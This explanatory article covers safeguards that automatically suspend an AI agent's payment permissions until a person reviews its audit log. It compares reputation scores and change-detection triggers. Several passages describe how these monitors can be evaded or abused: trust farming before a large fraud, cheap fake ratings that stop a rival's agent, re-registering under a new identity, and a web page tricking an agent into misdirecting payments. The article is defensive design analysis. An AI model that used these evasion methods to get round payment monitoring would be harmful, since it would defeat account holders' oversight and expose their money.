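# Automatic revocation of an AI agent's payment permissions pending human review of its audit logs

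## How an agent gets the power to pay, and how it can lose it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf, such as comparing prices and then placing an order. Some agents can now also pay for what they order. Automatic revocation of payment permissions is a proposed safeguard in which software scores an agent's conduct and removes its ability to pay when the score falls below a set level. The agent cannot pay again until a person has read the record of what it did. No company appears to have published results for the complete system, so the evidence comes from its separate parts and from similar older systems, such as banks' fraud checks on card payments.

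An agent's payment involves three parties besides the shop. The account holder is the person or firm whose money the agent spends. The operator is the firm or developer that runs the agent. The payment provider is the bank, card issuer, wallet or processor that carries out the payment. When an American shopper buys something through Muse, Meta's personal agent, the shopper is the account holder, Meta is the operator, and Stripe is the payment provider, supplying the wallet. Responsibility for mistakes is much less clear. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) lists four parties that could be responsible: the user who delegated the purchase, the agent's platform, the model's developer and the merchant. It warns that clear legal precedents may not exist yet.

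A payment permission is whatever lets the agent pay. It comes in several forms:

- A secret key is a string of characters that the agent's software presents or signs with when it pays, and it works for anyone who holds a copy.
- A one-time virtual card is a card number that works for a single purchase.
- A payment token is a stand-in for the real card details, which a card network creates so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the card number.
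- A signed mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what the account holder has allowed the agent to buy or pay.
- A prefunded wallet holds money that the account holder has set aside for the agent, so the balance is also the most the agent can spend.
- An on-chain allowance is a limit, written to a blockchain, on how much of the account holder's cryptocurrency the agent may move.
- An agent profile gives the agent its own identity inside the account holder's account at a shop, often with a spending limit.

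Payment companies disagree about which of these forms agents should use. Stripe gives Muse one-time cards for shops that do not accept its own wallet. Mastercard's management, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026), does not support one-time card numbers and wants tokens throughout. A single service can also combine forms. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* describes a service in which selected American users deposit money for a shopping agent called Instinct. Stripe converts the deposit into USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and keeps it in a wallet, but the shop receives a card payment. To stop that agent, someone would have to choose between blocking the wallet, blocking the card and cutting the agent's connection to both.

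### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how an agent can make a purchase, such as running shoes for less than $150, through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The account holder first connects the agent to Link through OAuth, the standard way to give one app limited access to another. The agent can then request money, but it never sees the underlying card or bank details. When it finds the shoes, it sends Link a spend request with some explanation of the purchase. Link notifies the account holder and releases a one-time card or token only after they approve the request on the web or on a phone. The card or token can have limits on amount, currency and merchant.

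The agent uses that credential at the checkout. If it pays by card, the payment then works like any other card payment. The shop's processor sends the details to the card issuer, the issuer approves or declines the payment, and the banks transfer the money afterwards. OpenAI warns users of ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on November 13, 2026, that even an approved payment doesn't guarantee an order until the shop confirms it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

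At launch, both wallets required a person to approve every purchase, but both companies plan to loosen this rule. Hill writes that Stripe will let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval, and OpenAI intends to add rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods. Walmart's Agent Profiles let customers choose between approving each purchase and allowing an agent to buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reported that the retailer had started to introduce them by late November.

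This kind of delegation needs a record of what the account holder agreed to. AP2, a payment protocol from Google, uses mandates for this. When the account holder is present for a purchase, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. An intent mandate sets the conditions under which the agent may buy while the account holder is away. The card network and the issuer also receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the account holder was present.

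Payments between programs can happen without any person involved. The most widely used system for them is x402, named after a long-unused web status code that means "Payment Required". Hodge (2026) describes the sequence in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. An agent requests a resource, such as a data lookup, and the server returns the code with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization attached. An intermediary called a facilitator then verifies the signature and broadcasts the payment to a blockchain. Hodge points out that nobody reviews anything between the signature and the broadcast, so the sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. A safeguard for these payments has to work without a person at the moment of payment and involve one later.

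### The proposal in its plainest form

The simplest published proposal is *agent FICO*, an undated post on the programmers' site DEV Community by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, who is building a payment product for agents called MnemoPay. Under it, an agent would earn access to money through its record, as a borrower does. The name comes from the FICO score, which American lenders use to judge borrowers.

The score is based on four measurements taken over a rolling 30-day window. The policy violation rate is how often the agent tries to exceed its spending caps or pay someone outside the approved list. The rollback rate is the share of proposed transactions aborted by the "governance layer", the software that checks what passes between the agent and the payment systems. Counterparty diversity measures whether the agent keeps to known vendors or tries to send money to unfamiliar wallets. Audit completeness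 measures whether the log holds every transaction with its full details.

The result is a score from 0 to 850. An agent at 750 or above has full access to the payment systems and high spending caps. From 650 to 749, it has lower caps, and a person must approve any payment above a certain amount. Below 650, it can read but cannot pay. Each transaction the agent proposes updates the score in real time. If the score drops below a threshold, the governance layer revokes the agent's payment permissions until a human reviews the audit log. This threshold is presumably the same 650, though the post does not connect the two.

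This is a product builder's post, and it reports no results. It doesn't give weights for the four inputs, explain how the author chose 650 and 750, or include data on how real agents would score. MnemoPay's product description, listed in the code package catalogue of the software-security company Socket, gives the range as 300 to 850 and mentions a stress test of 200,000 operations. A stress test can show that software keeps running under load, but not that the agents with low scores are the ones that misuse money. The description also rates an example agent with a score of 672 as "good", whereas the bands in the post would put that agent under restrictions. The thresholds therefore look provisional, and other developers who score agents have chosen different inputs.

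### Five steps, and three ways to restrict an agent

Whatever formula a builder picks, the safeguard runs as a loop of five steps:

1. The score changes, because the agent has proposed or made a payment and the software has recomputed its record.
2. The trigger fires. The trigger is the rule that turns a fall in the score, or in some designs a single serious event, into a stop.
3. The permission goes: the payment provider, or software in front of it, starts to refuse the agent's payments.
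4. A person reads the audit log, the record of what the agent was allowed to do, what it did and when.
5. That person restores the permission or ends it.

t49qnsx7qt-kpanks covers the first three steps in some detail and the last two in half a sentence. The post leaves open who the reviewer is, what would justify a restart, and what happens to the score afterwards. The last omission matters more than it might seem to. A stopped agent makes no new payments, so it cannot raise its score through good conduct, and its old violations stay in the calculation until they pass out of the 30-day window. If a reviewer found nothing wrong on the second day and simply switched the agent back on, its score would still be below 650 and the trigger could fire again at once. A workable version would need some way for the reviewer to correct the score, or to exempt the agent for a while.

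The word "revoke" also covers measures of different severity. A provider can lower a limit, as in the post's middle band, so that the agent keeps working with less money at risk. It can suspend the permission, so that the agent can't pay for anything until someone decides otherwise. Or it can end the permission permanently, as a Walmart customer does by deleting an agent's profile, and the account holder would then have to grant access again. Removal "until a human reviews the audit log" is a suspension. Below, "automatic stop" means a suspension of this kind, in which the agent loses its ability to pay without any human decision and stays suspended until a reviewer makes one. With some forms of permission, these measures are harder to tell apart in practice. A one-time card is useless after its purchase, so suspending an agent that pays with such cards mostly means refusing it the next one.

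### How much money agents move

The sums are still small. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, or roughly 26 cents each. Many had nothing to do with agents, since any scheduled script can use x402 and leaves the same trace. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year. Hodge classified addresses that repeatedly paid the same price as scripts, and acknowledges that this may miss agents that do a single job.

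Consumer purchases are larger. Agents bought about $20 million of goods over the busiest shopping week of 2026, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which relays the same reporting, specifies that these were orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and compares them with the $40 billion that Stripe processed in the same period a year earlier. The agents' share comes to about one dollar in two thousand. Agents could not spend a good part of that money at their own discretion, since Muse, for one, asks the user to approve the total of each purchase. An automatic stop would therefore protect even less money today than these figures suggest. The case for building one rests mostly on the delegation that Stripe, OpenAI and Walmart have planned or just begun.

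### What the design has to answer

An automatic stop could be a false alarm, meaning that the agent had done nothing wrong. A small test during the 2026 holiday season gives some idea of how easily this can happen. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes how the advertising group Dentsu let Muse and OpenAI's Dot agent shop with a credit card at four large retailers. The agents spent $1,845.64 across 22 orders. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, although Dentsu wanted the purchases, and Dentsu had to clear each one by hand before the test could continue. The bank was applying its ordinary fraud checks, not a reputation score, and 22 orders are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

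An agent can keep losing money until a stop takes full effect. Some of the loss occurs during the detection delay, which is the time or number of payments between the first wrong payment and the trigger. The rest occurs during the propagation time, which runs from the trigger until every party refuses the agent's payments. Visa envisages agents that transact thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 payments an hour, a stop that takes ten minutes to reach everyone lets through about 167 more payments. These would total a little over $40 at x402's average of 26 cents, or more than $8,000 at $50 each. Controls built for human shoppers may not help much with very small payments because, as Hodge notes, these fall below nearly every limit on value while exceeding nearly every limit on number.

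The remaining question is how long the agent stays stopped. The MnemoPay post sets no deadline for the review, so an agent that did nothing wrong could stay stopped while a subscription lapses or a supplier goes unpaid. A builder can't settle this separately from the other two questions, because raising the threshold from 650 to 700 would catch some bad agents sooner but would also stop more good ones, giving the same reviewers more logs to read.

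## What the score measures and who can move it

Software can compute a reputation score from the agent's own payments, as MnemoPay's 0-to-850 scale does, or from ratings that other people and programs give the agent. The choice determines who can trigger an automatic stop. A payment-based score changes mainly when the agent pays or tries to pay, but anyone who submits a rating can change a ratings-based score, and that may include a competitor who wants the agent to stop.

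### A score built from the agent's own payments

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) gives a much fuller formula than the MnemoPay post. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it is not an IETF standard. The IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission outside all of its publication streams, and the current version expires in February 2027. Sharif also appears to have a commercial interest in the idea, since the draft names AgentPass as the service that would compute the scores and Sharif's contact details link to AgentPass's website.

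The score runs from 0 to 100. An agent receives between 0 and 100 points on each of five dimensions, and each dimension makes up 20% of the total:

- Code attestation depends on whether a cryptographic check has matched the agent's code to its declared specification.
- Execution success is the share of the agent's past transactions that went through without an anomaly, a dispute or a reversal.
- Behavioural consistency measures how closely the amounts, recipients and timing of payments follow the agent's usual pattern.
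- Operational tenure measures how long the agent has held its registration and made payments.
- Anomaly history starts high and falls with the number and severity of anomalies.

A bonus, which can be negative, then moves this average up or down by at most 30 points. Each successful payment adds half a point. An attempt to exceed a spending limit subtracts 2 points, an anomaly 5, a failed identity check 10, and three or more simultaneous anomalies 20. Anomalies include a payment of more than five times the agent's average payment, more than ten payments within a minute, and payments outside the agent's usual hours. "Probing", defined as three or more payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the agent's limit per payment, subtracts 15 points. An idle agent loses 10 points after 30 days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90, and gets them back when it becomes active again.

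The result places the agent on one of five levels:

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum stay before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

Only L0 stops an agent completely, and an established agent can hardly reach it. Even with its bonus at the minimum of −30, the agent would have to average less than 50 across the five dimensions to finish below 20. Full marks for code and tenure contribute 40 points, so the other three dimensions would have to add less than 10, which means averaging less than about 17 out of 100.

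That would take a very long run of failures. Execution success covers past transactions, and Sharif doesn't limit it to recent ones. After 1,000 clean payments, an agent would have to make about 5,000 bad ones before its success rate fell to 17%. Until the dimensions respond, an agent with full marks on all five and the worst possible bonus still has a score of 70, which allows it to spend $5,000 a day. (The same arithmetic contradicts Sharif's remark that 90 idle days effectively return an agent to L0. They do so only if its score was below 50 beforehand.)

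Sharif's draft estimates that a thief who holds the agent's keys and imitates its habits perfectly would spend the full daily limit, $200,000 at L4, before detection becomes likely. This is a worst case, and a clumsier thief would trigger anomalies sooner. But in the worst case the daily limit is what contains the loss, and the score helps only because it was used to set that limit beforehand.

The people who run an agent can also raise its score deliberately. They could make small, honest payments for weeks and then one large fraudulent payment, a tactic Sharif calls trust farming. Sixty successful payments take the bonus from zero to its maximum, which would cost less than $16 at x402's average of 26 cents. The minimum stays slow this down, but they add up to only 51 days between L1 and L4. Sharif accepts that a patient attacker could get through, but suggests that running a legitimate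 operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. This seems optimistic when the limit is $50,000 per payment. The draft also hides the scores on individual dimensions from the public so that attackers can't work on the weakest one, but this doesn't help against trust farming, where the attacker owns the agent and can see those scores.

### Why an average reacts late

The delay isn't peculiar to Sharif's formula. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, propose a different average for networks in which agents share "skillsets", which are packaged abilities such as AI models or scripts. When an agent submits a skillset, software tests whether it does what the agent claims and rates it between 0 and 1. The agent's own score then becomes:

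new score = *w* × old score + (1 − *w*) × latest rating

The weight *w* determines how much the past counts. If the score falls below a revocation level, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) can blacklist the agent's key without waiting for a person.

The same formula could rate batches of payments. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.95, the revocation level is 0.6, and every new rating is 0. After *n* updates, the score is 0.95 × *w*ⁿ. With a weight of 0.9, the score is 0.62 after four updates and 0.56 after five, so the fifth triggers the stop. With a weight of 0.99, the stop takes 46 updates. It takes longer if only half of the payments in each batch go wrong and every rating is 0.5, with 15 updates needed at the lower weight and 150 at the higher one. If the agent misdirects a third of its payments, its score would settle at about 0.67 and never trigger the stop.

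The loss depends on how often the software updates the score. If it updates after every payment, an agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour reaches 46 updates in under three minutes, and at $50 a payment the loss is $2,300. With one update a day, the same 46 updates take a month and a half.

A builder could choose a much lower weight, such as 0.5. A single rating of 0 would then cut the score from 0.95 to 0.475 and stop the agent at once, even if the rating was a mistake. Such mistakes are likely when software supplies the ratings. Gao and colleagues' AI checker classified all 50 of their test models correctly, but it was right only about 84% of the time when it compared 1,478 claimed features of 171 real scripts with the code.

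A score is therefore better at sorting agents over weeks than at catching one that fails suddenly, for instance after its key is stolen. For sudden failures, a builder needs triggers that respond to a single event and ignore the agent's record. In Sharif's draft, probing leads to an immediate block as well as a lower score. Such rules can easily misfire. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment meets the draft's definition of probing if it buys three $90 pairs of shoes within an hour. The draft also treats more than ten transactions a minute as an anomaly, although its introduction describes agents that may make thousands a minute.

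An average can also combine kinds of work that have little in common. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give an example in which a single score would rank an agent with 500 debugging jobs and a 92% success rate above one with far fewer jobs but 30 expert-reviewed security audits, even though the second agent is the better choice for a security audit. They propose separate records for each type of work, in which an expert's review counts for more than an automated test, but they haven't tested the idea. Applied to payments, it would prevent an agent from earning the right to pay suppliers' invoices through hundreds of correct grocery orders. However, each record would contain fewer payments, so the software would have less data for assessing the agent.

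### Outsiders who can lower a score

Under Sharif's draft, an outsider seems able to damage an agent's record by trying to impersonate the agent and failing. To check an agent's identity, a shop or the scoring service sends it a random number, which the agent signs with its secret key. If the signature is wrong, Sharif requires the scoring service to record a possible impersonation, lower the agent's score and add to its count of anomalies. Sharif argues that outsiders can't trigger false anomalies because only someone with the agent's credentials can make payments in its name, but that argument doesn't seem to cover failed identity checks.

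Three failed attempts would take 30 points from the agent's score at the recommended rate. If they also reduced its anomaly history from 100 to 0, it would lose another 20. An agent with full marks and no bonus would drop from 100 to 50, and its daily limit would fall from $200,000 to $500. An agent that averaged less than 70 across the dimensions would fall to L0 and stop. Sharif limits how often anyone can request a check, which would slow the attack down. It would be better to record the failure without taking points from the agent the impostor named.

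Ratings expose an agent to outsiders far more. The largest body of evidence comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another stores feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every event in both registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in early 2026 until May 13, including 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. The study shows what happens to ratings when anyone can submit them, but the feedback mostly concerns agents as sellers of services, and the study doesn't examine any payment provider that stops agents because of such feedback.

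Almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The share with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task was 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent even one transfer of the type x402 uses for dollar-pegged coins.

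The ratings are also hard to compare because the standard doesn't fix a scale. The same field holds marks out of 5, marks out of 100, response times and revenues in dollars. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so a single reviewer can move an agent's score to almost any value. To bring an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, a reviewer submits one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0. The transaction fee for a rating was typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

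Research on fake reviews often concentrates on sellers who inflate their own scores. If a low score triggers an automatic stop, false reviews that lower someone else's score become at least as serious, because a competitor could stop an honest agent for less than a cent. The person checking the audit log would find nothing wrong, but the agent couldn't make payments until the check was finished.

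Restricting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent the extreme values, but lowering an agent's average would still take far fewer ratings than raising it. If the stopping level is 90 and an agent has 100 ratings, raising its average from 85 to 90 takes 50 perfect ratings, while lowering it from 95 to below 90 takes six zeros. This is because a perfect rating is only 10 points above the stopping level and a zero is 90 points below it. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 zeros, which would cost about 46 cents at Base's typical fee.

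It's less clear whether anyone already does this. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source, which suggests that one person controls several of them. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. When they recalculated scores without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no feedback left. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback had lowered the typical score by 9.1 points. This looks like suppression, but it may not be deliberate. Most ratings on that chain lie between 70 and 80 and appear to come from templates, and many automatic ratings in that range would lower a good agent's average.

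### Making a score harder to move

One remedy is to use the median, the middle rating, instead of the average. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as everyone else combined. This would protect an agent with thousands of independent ratings, but few agents have them. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 ratings on average, so five fake ones, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would usually outnumber the rest. Xiong and colleagues also recommend that registries limit each reviewer's influence and treat accounts with a common source of funds as a single reviewer. They found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

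Xiong and colleagues also recommend accepting a rating only if it refers to a real payment or a verified task. A competitor would then have to buy something before leaving a bad rating. At x402's average payment of 26 cents, the price of a rating on Base would rise almost a hundredfold, but it would still be small compared with the value of stopping a rival. The rule would do even less to stop people from inflating their own agents' scores, because they would get their money back, minus fees, while an attacker trying to lower a rival's score would have to pay the rival. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest that the cost of influencing a score should grow with what is at stake, for example through a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them.

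*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the global score with limits on how much money can flow to unfamiliar agents. In this protocol, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, counted in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these links connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended a fraudster $20 of trust in total, they can't have more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at any one time. Creating thousands of fake identities doesn't raise that limit, because every payment to those identities has to pass through the same links.

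Feedback changes these limits after each payment. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the capacity disappears permanently. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the protocol restores the capacity.

In simulations, the amount at risk didn't grow as fake identities were added, up to 10,000 of them. Under two simpler policies, which counted positive reviews or added up the value of reported deals, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. But AgentValve also turns away honest payments. On a network of 1,055 participants that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed from Ethereum transactions, it admitted only half of the attempted payments, even with chains of up to ten links. For 44% of the payments, the network didn't contain enough trust under any settings.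 On a simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more links, AgentValve admitted every payment with the same settings. Admitting a common payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents, or up to four-fifths of an average x402 payment.

AgentValve also makes suppression more expensive but does not prevent it. An attacker can buy from honest sellers and then complain, which destroys trust along the whole chain. The damage can reach the amount paid times one less than the maximum number of links, so with a limit of ten links, $1 of payments could destroy up to $9 of capacity. The attack reached this maximum in a network designed to be as vulnerable as possible. On the Ethereum network with a limit of eight links, the damage averaged 3.6 times the payment, compared with a maximum of 7. A builder who allows only short chains limits this damage but rejects more honest payments. With at most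 two links and a single chain per payment, the Ethereum network admitted just 13%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol limits the amount at risk at a given moment, not the total loss over time. If a buyer notices a fraud only after the deadline, the seller's capacity stays intact and the seller can cheat again. AgentValve is also limited as a basis for an automatic stop, because it protects buyers from dishonest sellers but doesn't detect when an account holder's own agent has started to buy the wrong things from honest ones. It could replace ratings of the shops that an agent pays, but a builder would still need to measure the agent's own conduct.

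### Returning under a new identity

Each of these scores belongs to an identity that the people behind an agent can often abandon. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this as an economic decision. In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its score and the length of its record, which together determine how much money others entrust to it. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or take part of the money and start again from a worse position.

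Suppose that an agent handles $10,000 in each period, earns a 2% fee, could steal half of the money, and would need $100 to set up a new identity. Stealing would bring in $4,900 after that cost, which is $4,700 more than the $200 fee for acting honestly. Ignoring interest and the cost of providing good service, theft stops being worthwhile only if the agent would then lose its fees for at least 24 periods. A better reputation discourages theft by raising the fees the agent can expect in the future, but it also increases the amount the agent could steal now.

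In the model, an agent that keeps its identity after a theft receives one very bad rating but keeps the long record behind its score. An agent that has to start again loses both the score and the record. Barring the old identity is therefore a harsher punishment than a bad rating, which is an argument for an automatic stop, provided that a new identity takes a long time to build up. Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example above, a deposit of $4,700 would cancel the gain from theft, but honest agents would have to tie up the same amount, which would make honest work less profitable.

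Under Sharif's draft rules, the operator of a stopped agent might prefer registering a new agent to waiting for a review. The new agent would have no anomalies on its record and, with verified code, could immediately qualify for L1 and $50 a day. The draft partly addresses this by keeping an agent's score when its key changes and by applying a combined daily limit to all of an operator's agents, though it doesn't set the amount. But it doesn't transfer a stopped agent's penalties to the operator's next agent.

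Charging for new identities could help in open markets. AgentValve charges new sellers a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive at the start, so a fraudster has to pay again each time they return under a new identity, though honest newcomers have to pay too. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits or low-risk trial tasks for agents without a record, but consider the right balance an open question.

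A bank or wallet company has a simpler option, because it usually knows whose money the agent spends. It can apply the stop to the account holder and refuse payments from any new agent on the same account. But a false alarm then does more harm, since a firm that runs twenty purchasing agents would lose the use of all of them because of one low score.

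## Setting the trigger

After choosing a score or a list of suspicious events, a builder still has to decide how much evidence justifies a stop. The trade-off between late stops and false alarms is easiest to follow with numbers, so this section uses an invented example.

Suppose a payment provider serves 10,000 agents. Five go wrong on a typical day, perhaps because someone has stolen a key or a web page has tricked the agent into paying the wrong people. The trigger stops four of the five, but it also stops 36 (0.36%) of the 9,995 agents that are working properly. Only four of the day's 40 stops, or 10%, are therefore correct.

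That is a poor result for a trigger that catches 80% of faults and leaves 99.64% of sound agents alone. The cause is the low base rate of faulty agents. Sound agents outnumber them by about 2,000 to one, so wrongly stopping just 0.36% of sound agents produces more stops than there are faulty agents. If 50 agents went wrong each day, the same trigger would make 40 right stops and about 36 wrong ones, so just over half of its stops would be right.

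### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether 10% is good enough depends on what the two kinds of stop cost. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is faulty, given the evidence so far. Let *L* be the loss that a rightful stop avoids, and *C* the cost of a wrongful one, such as missed purchases and late fees. On average, a stop gains *pL* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

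Suppose a wrongful stop costs $400 and a rightful one prevents 50 more wrong payments, totaling $5,000. Stopping the agent then saves money on average if the probability that the stop is rightful exceeds 400/5,400, or 7.4%. The trigger is right 10% of the time. Each day, its four rightful stops avoid $20,000 in losses and its 36 wrongful ones cost $14,400, for a net gain of $5,600.

If a longer review raises the cost of a wrongful stop to $1,200, the break-even rises to 19.4%. *L* stays at $5,000, because the fault would have run on for just as long without the stop. The trigger is still right 10% of the time, but the wrongful stops now cost $43,200 a day and the provider's customers lose $23,200 overall. If every hour of a wrongful stop costs $100, the review takes four hours in the first case and twelve in the second, and the trigger causes a net loss once reviews take longer than about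 five and a half hours.

If a provider chooses its trigger first and hires reviewers later, slow reviews can make a useful safeguard harmful, even if the software stays the same. A more sensitive trigger also slows reviews by producing more logs to check, and the longer wait makes every wrongful stop do more damage. The provider therefore has to set the trigger and the review time together, starting from the number of stops its reviewers can handle promptly.

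The 10% is also an average. The 40 stopped agents might be five that each have a 60% chance of being faulty and 35 that each have a 3% chance. Stopping the 35 would lose money even with the fast review, and the provider would gain roughly $14,000 a day by stopping only the other five. The rule works best when the provider applies it to each agent's probability.

It also assumes that whoever sets the trigger cares about both costs. A provider that refunds fraud but pays nothing for wrongful stops has a reason to treat *C* as almost zero and would then stop agents on very little evidence.

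### Adding up evidence, one payment at a time

A long average reacts slowly to a sudden fault, as the earlier examples with reputation scores showed. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is a standard way of detecting such a change quickly. It works in four steps:

1. The builder describes how sound and faulty agents pay. In this example, a sound agent pays a new recipient in 10% of its payments, and a faulty one in 50%.
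2. The software turns each payment into a unit of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of how much likelier that payment is from a faulty agent than from a sound one. A new recipient counts as ln(0.5/0.1), or +1.61. A familiar one counts as ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59.
3. The software adds this number to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software sets it back to zero.
4. The trigger fires when the total reaches a threshold.

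In symbols, with *W* for the total, *e* for the evidence from payment *n* and *b* for the threshold:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0, with a stop when *W*ₙ ≥ *b*

A sound agent's evidence averages −0.37 per payment, so its total keeps returning to zero. After a fault, the average is +0.51 and the total climbs. Resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative is essential, because otherwise an agent with 1,000 sound payments would have a total of about −368 and would have to make around 740 faulty payments to reach a threshold of 9.2. With the reset, a long clean record doesn't offset later faulty payments, so a fraudster gains nothing from trust farming.

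The threshold comes from a result that the statistician Gary Lorden published in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains it. If the threshold is ln(γ), a sound agent will make at least γ payments, on average, between false alarms. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is about 9.2. The total reaches 9.2 only when a faulty agent would be 10,000 times more likely than a sound one to produce a recent run of payments. Counting from any particular payment, a sound agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever producing such a run. The cumulative-sum test in effect starts a new count at every payment and fires when any count reaches the threshold. Lorden proved that the average wait is then at least 10,000 payments. The invented provider handles 360,000 payments a day, so it can expect no more than 36 false alarms a day, which is the source of the 0.36% figure.

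The average detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the evidence per payment. At about 0.5 units per payment, detection takes about 18 payments, or half a day, and $1,800 has gone by then. Lorden also showed that when false alarms must be rare, no other test with the same guarantee has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

Some faults end before the total reaches the threshold. A thief who makes five payments to new recipients and then disappears brings the total to only 8.05, so the trigger never fires. The provider could miss its fifth faulty agent this way. A simpler test, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that, for a given rate of false alarms, this test has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. The two tests can run side by side, with the Shewhart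 chart used to detect a single very unusual payment and the cumulative sum used to detect a series of mildly odd ones.

In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a stream of random numbers rose after the 500th, by too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative-sum test detected the rise after 60 more observations. With a threshold of 1, the test would have detected the rise sooner, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

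A higher threshold would save the invented provider money overall. Raising it from 9.2 to 11.5, or ln(100,000), cuts false alarms from 36 a day to fewer than four, which saves about $13,000 a day with the fast review. Detection then takes four or five payments longer, which costs about $1,800 a day across the four faulty agents.

Suppose instead that faults are faint, with each payment yielding only 0.05 units of evidence, and that they continue until someone stops them. The higher threshold then delays detection by 46 payments and costs about $18,400 a day. That is more than the $13,000 it saves with the fast review, but much less than the $38,900 it saves with the slow one. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), which applies the test to financial data, likewise finds that delays are long when the change is faint.

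These figures assume that the builder knows how sound and faulty agents behave, and that one payment doesn't influence the next. Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. If a firm opens a new office and its agent pays six new suppliers in a row, the total reaches 9.66 and the trigger fires. The account holder could prevent this stop by telling the provider about the new suppliers beforehand, for example in an updated mandate.

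### Smaller responses to weaker evidence

A provider can also lower an agent's limit. Suppose this costs the account holder $40 if the agent is sound, and avoids $3,000 of the $5,000 loss if it is faulty. By the same rule, lowering the limit beats doing nothing once the probability of a fault exceeds 40/3,040, or 1.3%. A full stop avoids another $2,000 but costs another $360 when it is wrong, so it beats the lower limit only above 360/2,360, or 15.3%. If a slow review triples both costs, the two levels rise:

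| Review | Lower the limit above | Stop the agent above |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Slow | 3.8% | 35.1% |

A 7.4% chance that the agent is faulty justifies a full stop when that is the provider's only option. If the provider can lower the agent's payment limit instead, a full stop requires about twice that probability, so an agent with a 10% chance of being faulty should keep paying under a lower limit.

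The closest published test of staged responses is in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026). Ogunsusi, who works in fraud risk at American Express, attached 1,422 simulated agents to a public set of artificial card transactions and added five kinds of attack. The system rejects payments that clearly break the agent's instructions, sends merely suspicious ones to review and approves the rest.

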